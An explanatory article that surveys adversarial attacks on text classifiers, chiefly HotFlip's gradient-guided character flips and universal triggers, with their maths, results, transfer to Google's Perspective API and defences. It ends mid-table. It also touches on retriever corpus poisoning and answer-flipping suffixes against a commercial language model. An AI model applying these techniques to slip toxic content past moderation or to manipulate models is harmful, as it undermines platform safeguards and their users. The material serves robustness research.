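# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: HotFlip, TextFooler, universal triggers and DeepFool compared

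## What it means to fool a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Email providers use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online platforms use them to flag abusive comments or fabricated news. In research, the most common task is deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. An adversarial attack alters a text so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier, or the victim.

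The change can be very small. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but as negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaces "perfect". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which changing one letter is enough. Its classifier labeled a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday as World with 57% confidence, but as Science/Technology with 95% confidence after "mood" was changed to "mooP".

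### From text to scores

A neural classifier works on numbers, so text is first split into tokens, which may be characters, whole words or pieces of words, and each token is then converted to numbers. The simplest numerical form is a one-hot vector, which has one position for every entry in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of "bad", "film", "good" and "the", the word "good" is (0, 0, 1, 0). One-hot vectors hold no information about meaning, so "good" is exactly as far from "bad" as from "film".

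The classifier therefore multiplies the one-hot vector by a table of learned numbers, which selects the token's row. That row, often a few hundred numbers long, is the token's embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in their survey, *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*. Further layers combine the embeddings into one score per label, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and researchers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

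The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For a text x with correct label y, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss over many labelled texts. An attacker changes the text to raise the loss, while the parameters stay fixed. This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label and lowers the loss computed for that label instead. With only two labels, both attacks have the same goal.

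The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. A single backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses for the parameters, yields all of them at once. For a change from x to x′ the gradient supplies an estimate of the new loss:

J(x′, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y) · (x′ − x)

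Attackers value gradients because they can use them to rank thousands of possible changes with a quick multiplication, without running the classifier on each altered text. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that this estimate of each change's effect assumes that the loss is close to a straight line around x and that the rest of the text stays fixed while one element changes. They think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but that the search usually finds a text that fools the classifier anyway.

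### Why text is not like an image

These attacks began with pictures. In the standard illustration, which Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, retell, someone adds imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda and the classifier reports a gibbon with high confidence. One well-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

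x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

No single pixel change is visible, but together the changes alter the classifier's output. The method works only because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, for example from 0.500 to 0.503, and remain valid.

Words have no such near neighbours. Adding a little noise to the one-hot vector for "good" gives a vector that corresponds to no word, and adding it to the embedding gives a point between words. To get back to readable text, the attacker has to move to an actual word, and that move may be much larger than the gradient step or in a different direction. DeepFool, an image attack that researchers later adapted to text, faces this problem.

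Two different strings of text are never truly indistinguishable to a reader, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out, and changing a single word can change the correct label. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentiment, so a classifier that switches its label has made no mistake. Xu and colleagues add a less obvious case, replacing "good" with "tolerable", where the sentence looks much the same but the sentiment has arguably flipped. A picture that still looks like a panda keeps its correct label, but similar sentences can have different ones, so text attacks need a separate requirement that the correct label stay the same. Without it, an attacker could "succeed" by replacing every "amazing" with "awful".

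Researchers use two kinds of closeness to the original text as a substitute for invisibility. Character-level attacks alter letters, assuming that a reader will recover the intended word from a typo. Word-level attacks replace whole words, normally with something close in meaning. Misspellings are easy to spot, and a spell-checker can often repair them. A misspelt word is also usually missing from the vocabulary of a classifier that works with whole words, so the classifier treats it as an unknown token and the attack in effect deletes the word. Xu and colleagues left character changes out of their experiments for that reason.

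Synonyms pass a spell-check, but they are hard to find automatically. Neighbours in an ordinary embedding space include antonyms such as "fast" and "slow", because opposites appear in the same contexts. Roth and colleagues describe the usual remedy, counter-fitted embeddings, in which a further processing step moves synonyms closer together and related non-synonyms further apart.

Most attacks compute a new alteration for each text. A universal attack instead searches for one fixed sequence of tokens that causes the wrong prediction when added to any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that this makes misuse easier, since one person can compute the sequence and give it to anyone. The search is harder, however, because the sequence has to work on average over a whole dataset, while an ordinary attack can exploit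 the quirks of a single text.

### What the attacker can see

How an attack works depends mostly on how much of the classifier the attacker can inspect. With white-box access, which HotFlip and DeepFool need, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A realistic example is an attacker who notices that a website filters comments with a freely downloadable model and runs an identical copy at home. A company testing its own classifier also has white-box access.

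Score-based access is narrower. The attacker submits texts and gets back the predicted label with its confidence scores. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed TextFooler for this setting in *Is BERT Really Robust?* Public moderation services are a natural target. Google's Perspective API returns a toxicity score for any comment a user sends it, so someone who wants to post an insult can try variants and keep those that lower the score. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting spaces or dots between the letters was enough to change that score drastically.

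Many deployed systems reveal only the predicted label. An attacker with this label-only access is like a spammer who mails test messages to his own account and checks which folder they land in. Xu and colleagues consider this setting more realistic than the score-based one, and *TextDecepter* (2020) gives the reason that an operator can easily hide the scores. It is also much harder, because the label stays the same until a change flips it, so the attacker learns little from failed attempts about whether he is getting closer. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) deals with this by starting from a heavily altered text that the victim already misclassifies, then working back towards the original. Researchers are still developing label-only attacks, and *OASIS* (2026) is a recent example.

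Some attackers cannot query the victim model, or would risk detection by doing so. They can still build an adversarial text against a model of their own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim. They may train their model on data similar to the victim's, as Wallace and colleagues suggest, or, where some querying is possible, on labels from the victim itself. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes up the strictest version, in which the attacker sees no output from the victim during the search and gets one attempt per text. Someone publishing a fabricated news story might face these limits, since submitting two hundred drafts would expose him. Universal triggers also suit this attacker, because finding a trigger phrase requires gradients, but someone else can then use it without access to any model.

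Terminology varies between papers. "Black-box" usually covers both score-based and label-only access, which *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls "soft-label" and "hard-label" respectively.

### The parts of an attack

Published attacks are more alike than they look. Morris and colleagues divide each one into a goal, a set of allowed changes (which they call a "transformation"), a set of constraints and a search method. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), a companion paper by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, states the same idea formally. Let F be the victim model and x the original text. The attacker looks for an altered text x′ for which a goal function G(F, x′) and every constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are true.

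In the attack on the "spotless" sentence, the goal was any label other than positive, and the allowed change was to swap a word for a near neighbour in a counter-fitted embedding space. The constraints included a matching part of speech and a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new one. The search went through the words in order of their influence on the prediction. The same allowed change, constraints and search can be used to attack a translation system if the goal is instead to change every word of the output.

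The search method matters because there are too many possible versions of a text to try them all. A 20-word sentence with 50 permitted substitutes for each word has 51²⁰ possible versions, about 1.4 × 10³⁴. A greedy search makes the best single change it can find, keeps it, and repeats. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, which takes more computation but often finds better combinations. Genetic algorithms maintain a population of altered texts and combine parts of the promising ones.

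Constraints on text attacks serve the same purpose as the requirement that changes to an image be invisible. Morris and colleagues sort them into four kinds and use a line of Shakespeare to show how each can be violated. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar, and "5umm3r's" strays too far from the original spelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make readers suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. A plagiarist trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who share a pirated document know that someone has tampered with it and don't mind as long as they can still read the content.

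An attack with looser constraints will succeed more often even if its search is no better, so TextAttack's maintainers advise against comparing the library's ready-made attacks directly.

### Measuring success

Two figures recur in this literature. After-attack accuracy is the victim's accuracy on the test texts once the attack has done its work. The attack success rate counts only the texts that the victim classified correctly to begin with, since a text with the wrong label already needs no attack. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right before the attack and 18 right after it. The after-attack accuracy is 18%. The attack overturned 72 of the 90 correct answers, so the attack success rate is 72/90, or 80%. With A for the original accuracy and A′ for the after-attack accuracy:

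attack success rate = (A − A′) / A

In a real example from TextAttack's documentation, a film-review classifier got 157 of 200 reviews right, and a misspelling attack made it misclassify 128 of those. The attack's success rate was 81.5% (128 of 157), and accuracy after the attack was 14.5% (29 of 200). Converting between the two figures is exact only when the attack leaves the initially wrong texts alone. A universal trigger is added to every text and may accidentally correct a wrong answer, so the conversion is only approximate for such triggers.

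Besides success, researchers report how much of the text an attack changes and, for attacks without gradients, how many queries it sends to the victim model. The perturbation rate is the share of words or characters changed. In the film-review case, the attack changed 15.5% of the words and used 32.7 queries, on average. Edit distances count individual changes. Hamming distance counts only replacements, while Levenshtein distance also counts insertions and deletions. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much the word sequences of two texts overlap.

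Researchers commonly measure similarity of meaning with a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Fluency is harder to measure. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated incoherent jumbles of words as very acceptable, so they switched to the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence.

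None of these numbers measures whether the original label still applies. Changing "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie" replaces one word of five and leaves the sentence fluent, but it reverses the label. Only people can judge whether a label still applies, and *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) defines two criteria to ask them about. An altered text has validity if human readers still give it its original label, and naturalness if they take it for ordinary human writing. Both matter to a real attacker, who gains nothing by getting hate speech past a filter if readers no longer find it hateful, and whose phishing email will put its target on guard if the English is strange.

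Validity depends on whether the correct label stays the same, and preserving a text's meaning usually but not always preserves its label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### The usual test sets and victims

A handful of datasets account for most of the published results. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues.

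- SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank): sentences from film reviews, positive or negative in the version that attack papers use.
- MR: single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, positive or negative, about 20 words each.
- IMDB: whole film reviews, positive or negative, about 215 words.
- Yelp: customer reviews of businesses, about 152 words, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive.
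- AG's News: news items of about 43 words under World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology.
- SNLI: pairs of short sentences, where the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The length of a text affects what an attack can do to it. An attack limited to changing 10% of the words can change two in a typical MR sentence and about 21 in an IMDB review.

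Most of the victim models are of three types. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the text and responds to short runs of neighbouring tokens. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the tokens in order and keeps a running summary; many versions also process them in reverse. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a network in which each token's representation depends on all the other tokens. Google pre-trained it on a large body of text, and researchers adapt it to a task with labelled examples. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters.

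Before any attack, the CNN, LSTM and BERT classifiers had accuracies of 79.9%, 82.2% and 85.8% on MR, and between 95% and 97% on Yelp. An after-attack accuracy of 10% therefore corresponds to a success rate of roughly 87% to 88% on MR and about 90% on Yelp.

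## HotFlip: choosing character changes by gradient

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for an attacker with white-box access to a classifier that processes text character by character. Its basic operation, a flip, replaces one character with another at one position. A news item of 200 characters in a 70-character alphabet allows 13,800 different flips, since each position can take any of 69 new characters. To find the most damaging flip, HotFlip estimates the effect of every one from a single forward and backward pass on the original text, instead of running the classifier on all 13,800 altered texts.

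### A flip as a vector

Suppose that the j-th character of the i-th word is a, and the attacker is considering changing it to b. In the one-hot vector for that position, the 1 has to move from a's entry to b's. The attacker can write this change as a vector v with the same shape as the whole encoded text. It has −1 at the entry for the old character, +1 at the entry for the new one and 0 everywhere else:

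v = (0, …, 0, −1, 0, …, 0, +1, 0, …, 0)

Adding v to the encoded text x gives exactly the encoding of the altered text, so the attacker never ends up between two characters. The general estimate of the new loss therefore applies directly, with v as the difference x′ − x. Because v has only two non-zero entries, only two slopes remain:

estimated rise in loss = ∇ₓJ(x, y) · v = ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

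HotFlip estimates how much swapping one character for another would change the loss by taking the slope of the loss for the new character at that position and subtracting the slope for the old one. The backward pass gives slopes even for characters that are not in the text, because the network multiplies every entry of a one-hot vector, including the zeros, by the embedding table.

Take an alphabet of four letters, a, c, o and t, and the text "cat". The slopes below are invented.

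| Position | a | c | o | t | Best flip | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now c) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | c → t | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| 2 (now a) | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | a → o | 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 |
| 3 (now t) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | t → a | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

HotFlip would change "cat" to "cot". Replacing the "t" with an "a" would raise the estimated loss by only 0.2, because although an "a" in third position has the largest slope in the table (0.6), the "t" already there has a slope of 0.4. If the classifier began with a loss of 0.11 (a probability of 0.9 for the correct label), the estimated loss after the flip to "cot" is 1.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.36. With two labels, that would change the prediction.

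Later work usually writes the same estimate with embeddings. If e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, the estimated rise is (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑJ, where ∇ₑJ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The two forms are equal, and the second works for any vocabulary of tokens. Wallace and colleagues use it to find universal triggers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose token replacements that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

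### Insertions and deletions

Inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips. To turn "cat" into "coat", the attacker changes the second position from a to o, the third from t to a, and the fourth from padding (a filler symbol that brings every word up to a fixed length) to t. In a deletion, each later letter moves one place to the left and padding fills the gap at the end. The estimated rise is the sum of the differences for all the flips.

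A longer chain of flips can score higher simply because it has more terms to add up. Suppose that in the fourth position the slope is 0.3 for "t" and 0 for padding. The insertion then scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4, ahead of the 0.9 for the plain flip to "cot". Ebrahimi and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. A chain of N flips has N entries of −1 and N entries of +1, so √(2N) is the length of its vector, and the division puts all operations on the same scale. The flip now ranks higher, with a score of 0.9/√2, or 0.64, against 1.4/√6, or 0.57, for the insertion. The correction may matter less in practice, since Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two kinds of normalisation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* and found that they had little impact.

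### Searching for several changes

One flip is often not enough. With a budget of 8 changes in a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, there are about 3 × 10²⁸ combinations, so HotFlip uses beam search. It computes the gradients for the original text and keeps, say, the ten most promising changes. It then runs a forward and a backward pass on each of the ten altered texts to get new estimates that account for the first change. It keeps the ten best pairs of changes, ranked by the sum of their estimates. The search continues until the classifier gives a wrong label or the budget runs out.

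With a beam of width b and a budget of r changes, HotFlip's beam search takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For b = 10 and r = 8, that is 80 of each. A beam search that measured the actual loss for every possible change would need b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, this is 10 × 8 × 200 × 70, or 1.12 million.

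Ebrahimi and colleagues timed both versions on 100 short texts, averaging 44 characters, with an 80-character alphabet. They gave the gradient version a beam of 10 and the version that measures real losses a beam of 5, because the gradient version is less thorough at each step. Both fooled the classifier on every text. The real-loss version found better changes and needed only one for 59% of the texts, compared with 34% for the gradient version. On average, the gradient version needed about one extra character change per text, but it was far faster. A one-change attack took 0.11 seconds with gradients and 10.3 seconds with real losses, and attacks that needed three or more changes took 2.7 seconds and 705 seconds.

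### Where the estimate misleads

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a flip changes one entry of the input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimate will be too high if the loss rises steeply at first and then levels off. HotFlip will also miss a good flip if the loss is flat near the original text and rises only further out.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou measured the size of this problem on a system that translates German into English. In every word of each test sentence, they made the flip estimated to raise the loss most, then compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61 (1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order), and the estimates varied less than the true values. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking changes, which is all the search uses it for.

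An attacker who relies on the gradient alone will often miss the best change. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested this on dense retrievers, which are search models that represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to a query. The token the gradient ranked first was the best replacement only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. Those models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so the figures may not carry over to an alphabet of 70 characters.

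The usual remedy is to shortlist candidates by gradient and then run the model on each one. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) describes an attack that shortlists 100 tokens at each step and keeps the one with the best actual score. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a similar version, called HotFlip+, on a character-level classifier of toxic comments. HotFlip+ needed 3.2 flips per text on average, against 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

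### Results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their main classification experiment on AG's News, with 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, which builds a vector for each word using convolutions over its characters, then processes the words in order with a two-layer LSTM. The attack could change at most 10% of the characters in a text, and no more than one per word. It chose the changes using beam search with a width of 10.

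The attack also had to turn each changed word into one outside the vocabulary. This rule was meant to stop it from turning one real word into another, which could change the meaning. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou give an example from German translation, where changing one letter turns "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), so a system that outputs "nude" has translated correctly. The rule makes the altered texts more likely to keep their correct label, but it also means that every successful attack leaves visible misspellings.

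HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of the texts. It changed just over 4% of the characters on average to reach a confidence of 0.5, and 5.28% to reach 0.9. One or two changes were enough in 30% of the successful cases. A greedy search did worse, especially when the attacker wanted high confidence.

Making the same number of character changes as HotFlip, but at random, fooled the classifier on only 2.7% of texts at 0.5 confidence. A beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients reached 6.2%. So the classifier coped well with ordinary typos, and the attack succeeded because it used gradients to find the few changes that affected the classification.

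The network's vectors for altered words suggest why changing a single letter can matter so much. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words with the most similar vectors. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest word was "moral". "Lowered" without its first letter was closest to "powered", and "talk" spelled "taln" was closest to "tall". The rest of the network therefore receives input that resembles a different word, although a person would see a misspelling of the original.

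### What readers made of the altered news

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether the altered texts kept their topics by having at least three crowd workers label each of 600 news items, 150 from each of four classes. The classifier had labelled all the items correctly before the attack, and HotFlip had altered half of them so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones, a fall of 1.78 percentage points. At least one worker chose the right label for 98.3% of the clean texts and 98% of the altered ones. The share of texts that all three workers labelled correctly was 7.95 points lower for the altered texts, so the misspellings made some items harder for people to classify.

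This is good evidence of validity for news topics, though a reader who stumbles over one word can usually still work out the topic from the rest of the item. The test does not measure naturalness, because the workers only chose a topic and nobody asked them whether the text looked tampered with. A reader can file a story containing "mooP" under World and still notice the strange capital letter, so the result does not show that HotFlip's changes are hard to spot.

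### Training on the altered texts

HotFlip is fast enough to use in adversarial training, where a developer generates altered texts as training proceeds and adds them, with their correct labels, to the training examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text. To save time, they skipped the beam search and made all the best-scoring flips at once after a single backward pass, ignoring how the flips affect each other. Training still took four to five times as long as usual. For translation models, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou later cut this to about three times as long by choosing the best change in each word separately.

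The table compares this method with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

| | Baseline | Dropout | Trained on HotFlip examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered test texts | 8.27% | 7.81% | 7.65% |
| HotFlip's success rate | 98.16% | 93.59% | 69.32% |

Adversarial training cut HotFlip's success rate by almost 29 percentage points, increased the number of flips the attacker needed, and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary texts. But the attack still worked on more than two texts in three, which is too many for a spam filter or moderation system to rely on this defence alone. The figure also covers only HotFlip, and a different search might find changes that HotFlip misses.

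Certified defences address that last problem by proving that no attack within a given limit can succeed. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) do this for character-level convolutional classifiers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They calculate the most that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can shrink the gap between the correct label's score and any other label's score. If the gap is 2.5 and one edit can shrink it by at most 1, no two edits can change the prediction.

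The guarantee is still weak and comes with lower accuracy. On AG's News, their best classifier was right on 74.80% of unaltered texts, compared with 91.73% for HotFlip's undefended victim, a larger network. They could certify 38.80% of texts against any single edit and 13.93% against any two. When they tried every possible single edit, the classifier withstood all of them on 62.07% of texts, so the method fails to certify many texts that are safe from single edits. Certification is much faster, though, taking about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

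### Replacing whole words

The arithmetic is the same if each one-hot vector stands for a word, and the number of passes does not grow with the vocabulary. The difficulty is keeping the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word flip only under three constraints:

- The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words must exceed a threshold.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
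- The old word must not be a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and the new word must not be another form of the old one.

HotFlip attacked a word-level CNN trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). It used word embeddings trained further on the sentiment data to keep words with opposite meanings apart.

The attack produced only 41 successful examples with one or two flips, or 2% of the test texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, "satisfying" replaces "pleasing" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". The gradient may point to thousands of words at a given position, but very few are close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech. Five crowd workers compared each altered text with its original, and at least four agreed that the sentiment had not changed in 32 of the 41, which leaves about a fifth of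 the examples in doubt even with these limits on word choice.

The low figure reflects the constraints more than the strength of the classifier. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker replace a single word with a legible misspelling outside the vocabulary, the success rate rose to 22.1%. Training on such examples reduced it to 9.2%. Lowering the similarity threshold also produces more adversarial examples, but they are of lower quality.

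### Classifiers that work with pieces of words

The character-level version has a more basic limit, since it needs a classifier that takes characters as input. BERT and most later models take pieces of words, and changing one letter can change how the tokenizer splits the word. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token, and "bosfon", which is split into "bo", "sf" and "on". There is no slope for changing "t" to "f" because the model doesn't receive either letter as a separate input.

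They solve this by splitting a chosen word into pieces in advance and using gradients to replace the middle pieces with others of similar appearance and length. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, instead test character changes by querying the model, without gradients. On a BERT classifier for AG's News, their attack succeeded on 98.51% of texts with 3.68 character edits on average, while Liu and colleagues' method succeeded on 86.72% with 15.71.

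### Distilling HotFlip into an attack without gradients

HotFlip starts from scratch on every new text and needs the target classifier's gradients each time. Gil and colleagues dealt with both problems by training a second network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip, a process known as distillation.

They first trained their own toxicity classifier, the source model, on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip against it on 13,815 toxic comments, flipping characters in each until the probability of "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example that paired the text before the flip with the position and new character HotFlip had chosen. They trained a bidirectional LSTM to predict both from the text alone. To attack a new comment, the LSTM predicts a flip, applies it and repeats this on the result. The attack needs no gradients and takes 12 milliseconds per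 flip.

Against the source model, the best version of DistFlip needed an average of 5.05 flips per comment, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10 and 56 for random flips. About 15% of the comments raised these averages because they mostly repeated the same profanity many times. On the other 85%, DistFlip needed 1.88 flips. It was 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 5 and 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 10.

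Gil and colleagues then tested whether the attack transferred to Google's Perspective API, whose model is not public. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own source model no longer rated them toxic, before scoring them with Perspective. With 5 flips per comment, the average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" in "This article sucks" lowered the comment's score from 0.93 to 0.22. In 42% of cases, the label changed from toxic (above 0.7) to either uncertain (0.3 to 0.7) or non-toxic (below 0.3), so fewer than 42% were rated non-toxic.

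Five annotators still judged 87.6% of the attacked comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic ones. They saw comments altered by a slightly different version of DistFlip from the one used on the API, but both versions make the same kind of change.

The 2019 result shows that an attacker can use what HotFlip reveals about one model to attack another that he cannot inspect. Both models were classifiers trained for the same task, and misspelling a swear word is likely to help against either. Li and colleagues found much poorer transfer between dense retrievers. They used HotFlip to build 50-token passages that one retriever would return for many different queries, but the passages did badly against other retrievers. Each passage is fitted to the way one model arranges its vectors, and another model is unlikely to arrange them the same way.

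## Universal adversarial triggers: one phrase for every input

Wallace and colleagues adapted HotFlip's estimate to search for universal triggers, phrases meant to work on any input rather than a single text. Their best-known trigger is "zoning tapping fiennes". When they put these three words in front of positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier rated most of the reviews negative.

### The objective

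A universal trigger is a targeted attack on a whole dataset at once, so the attacker lowers the average loss for his chosen label over all its texts. Let x be a text, t the trigger, t ⊕ x the two joined together and ỹ the label the attacker wants. He looks for:

t* = argmin_t E_{x∼D}[J(t ⊕ x, ỹ)]

E_{x∼D} is the expected value over texts drawn from the dataset D, and argmin_t gives the trigger t that minimizes this value. To make the classifier label positive reviews as negative, the attacker fills D with positive reviews and sets ỹ to "negative".

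This objective favours triggers that work fairly well on most texts. Suppose D holds two reviews. A trigger that gives the wanted label a probability of 0.6 on both has an average loss of 0.51. A trigger that gives it 0.99 on one review and 0.05 on the other has an average loss of 1.50.

### The search

The attacker first chooses a length, since longer triggers work better and shorter ones attract less attention. The trigger starts as filler, such as "the the the". The search then repeats these steps on one batch of texts after another:

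1. Add the current trigger to the front of every text in the batch.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass, and average the gradient over the batch. This gives one average gradient for each position in the trigger.
3. Starting at the leftmost position, take the dot product of the average gradient with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary.
4. Shortlist the words with the lowest results (20 of them in the attack on film reviews), and measure the batch's actual loss with each one in place.
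5. Keep the best version of the trigger, or several versions if using beam search, and move one position to the right.

The third step uses HotFlip's first-order estimate, but the attacker looks for the lowest value because he is trying to lower the loss for ỹ. The old word adds the same amount to every candidate's estimate, so the attacker can leave it out when ranking them.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the gradients at the first position are (0.4, −0.2) for one review and (0.2, −0.6) for another. The average is (0.3, −0.4). A word with the embedding (−0.5, 0.8) scores 0.3 × (−0.5) + (−0.4) × 0.8 = −0.47, while a word with the embedding (0.6, 0.5) scores −0.02, so the first word is the better candidate.

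For every model that Wallace and colleagues attacked, computing these dot products for the whole vocabulary took less time than one forward pass. Testing more shortlisted words improved the results greatly, but a wider beam made little or no difference for classifiers, so they kept only one version of the trigger at each step in word-level attacks. Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, which suggests that a classifier has many effective triggers. They also tried moving the embeddings a small step along the gradient and picking the nearest real words, but that search took longer to converge.

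### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs gradients only during the search, and they can come from a substitute model if the trigger transfers.

The attacker also needs sample texts, though perhaps very few. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) built triggers from a single text by averaging the gradients over slightly altered copies of its embeddings. In most cases these triggers were at least half as effective as those found by searching over batches of real data, but they sometimes failed completely against CNNs.

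In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) also worked without gradients. They attacked Jev, a commercial language model that answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer. Using only those probabilities, they found suffixes of at most 32 tokens that changed correct answers from "yes" to "no". One suffix per dataset changed the answer on 43% of held-out documents, ranging from 10% on AG's News to 67% on patents. A neutral note of the same kind changed no answers. A suffix built on scientific papers also changed 90–100% of the answers on five other datasets, which asked different questions. The target answer was always "no", so much of this transfer could come from the suffix pushing Jev towards "no" regardless of the question.

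Researchers have also turned gradient-guided token search on generative language models.

### Results on film reviews

Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST, with an overall accuracy of 86.4%. They banned words on a published sentiment list from the triggers, because a trigger such as "amazing" would change the sentiment for human readers too.

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. On positive reviews, one word cut accuracy to 46% and ten words cut it to 13%. But a ten-word trigger is a large change to a short input, making up a third of the text when added to a 20-word sentence.

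They also attacked a classifier that used ELMo, a model that computes each word's vector from its context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to search, so they searched over characters. One invented four-character word, "u^{b", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) report an even larger effect on a CNN, with two-word triggers cutting its accuracy to below 3% on both MR and SST. However, one of their examples puts the trigger "charming" in front of "this movie is such a waste!", so part of the drop may come from trigger words that express an opinion themselves. After they removed the altered texts that a sentence encoder rated too different from the originals, accuracy under attack was 28–30%.

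### "Nobody" and the biases of SNLI

SNLI's three labels are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. Wallace and colleagues added a one-word trigger to the front of the second sentence. To find the triggers, they averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). They left a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, out of the search to test whether the triggers transferred to it.

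| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
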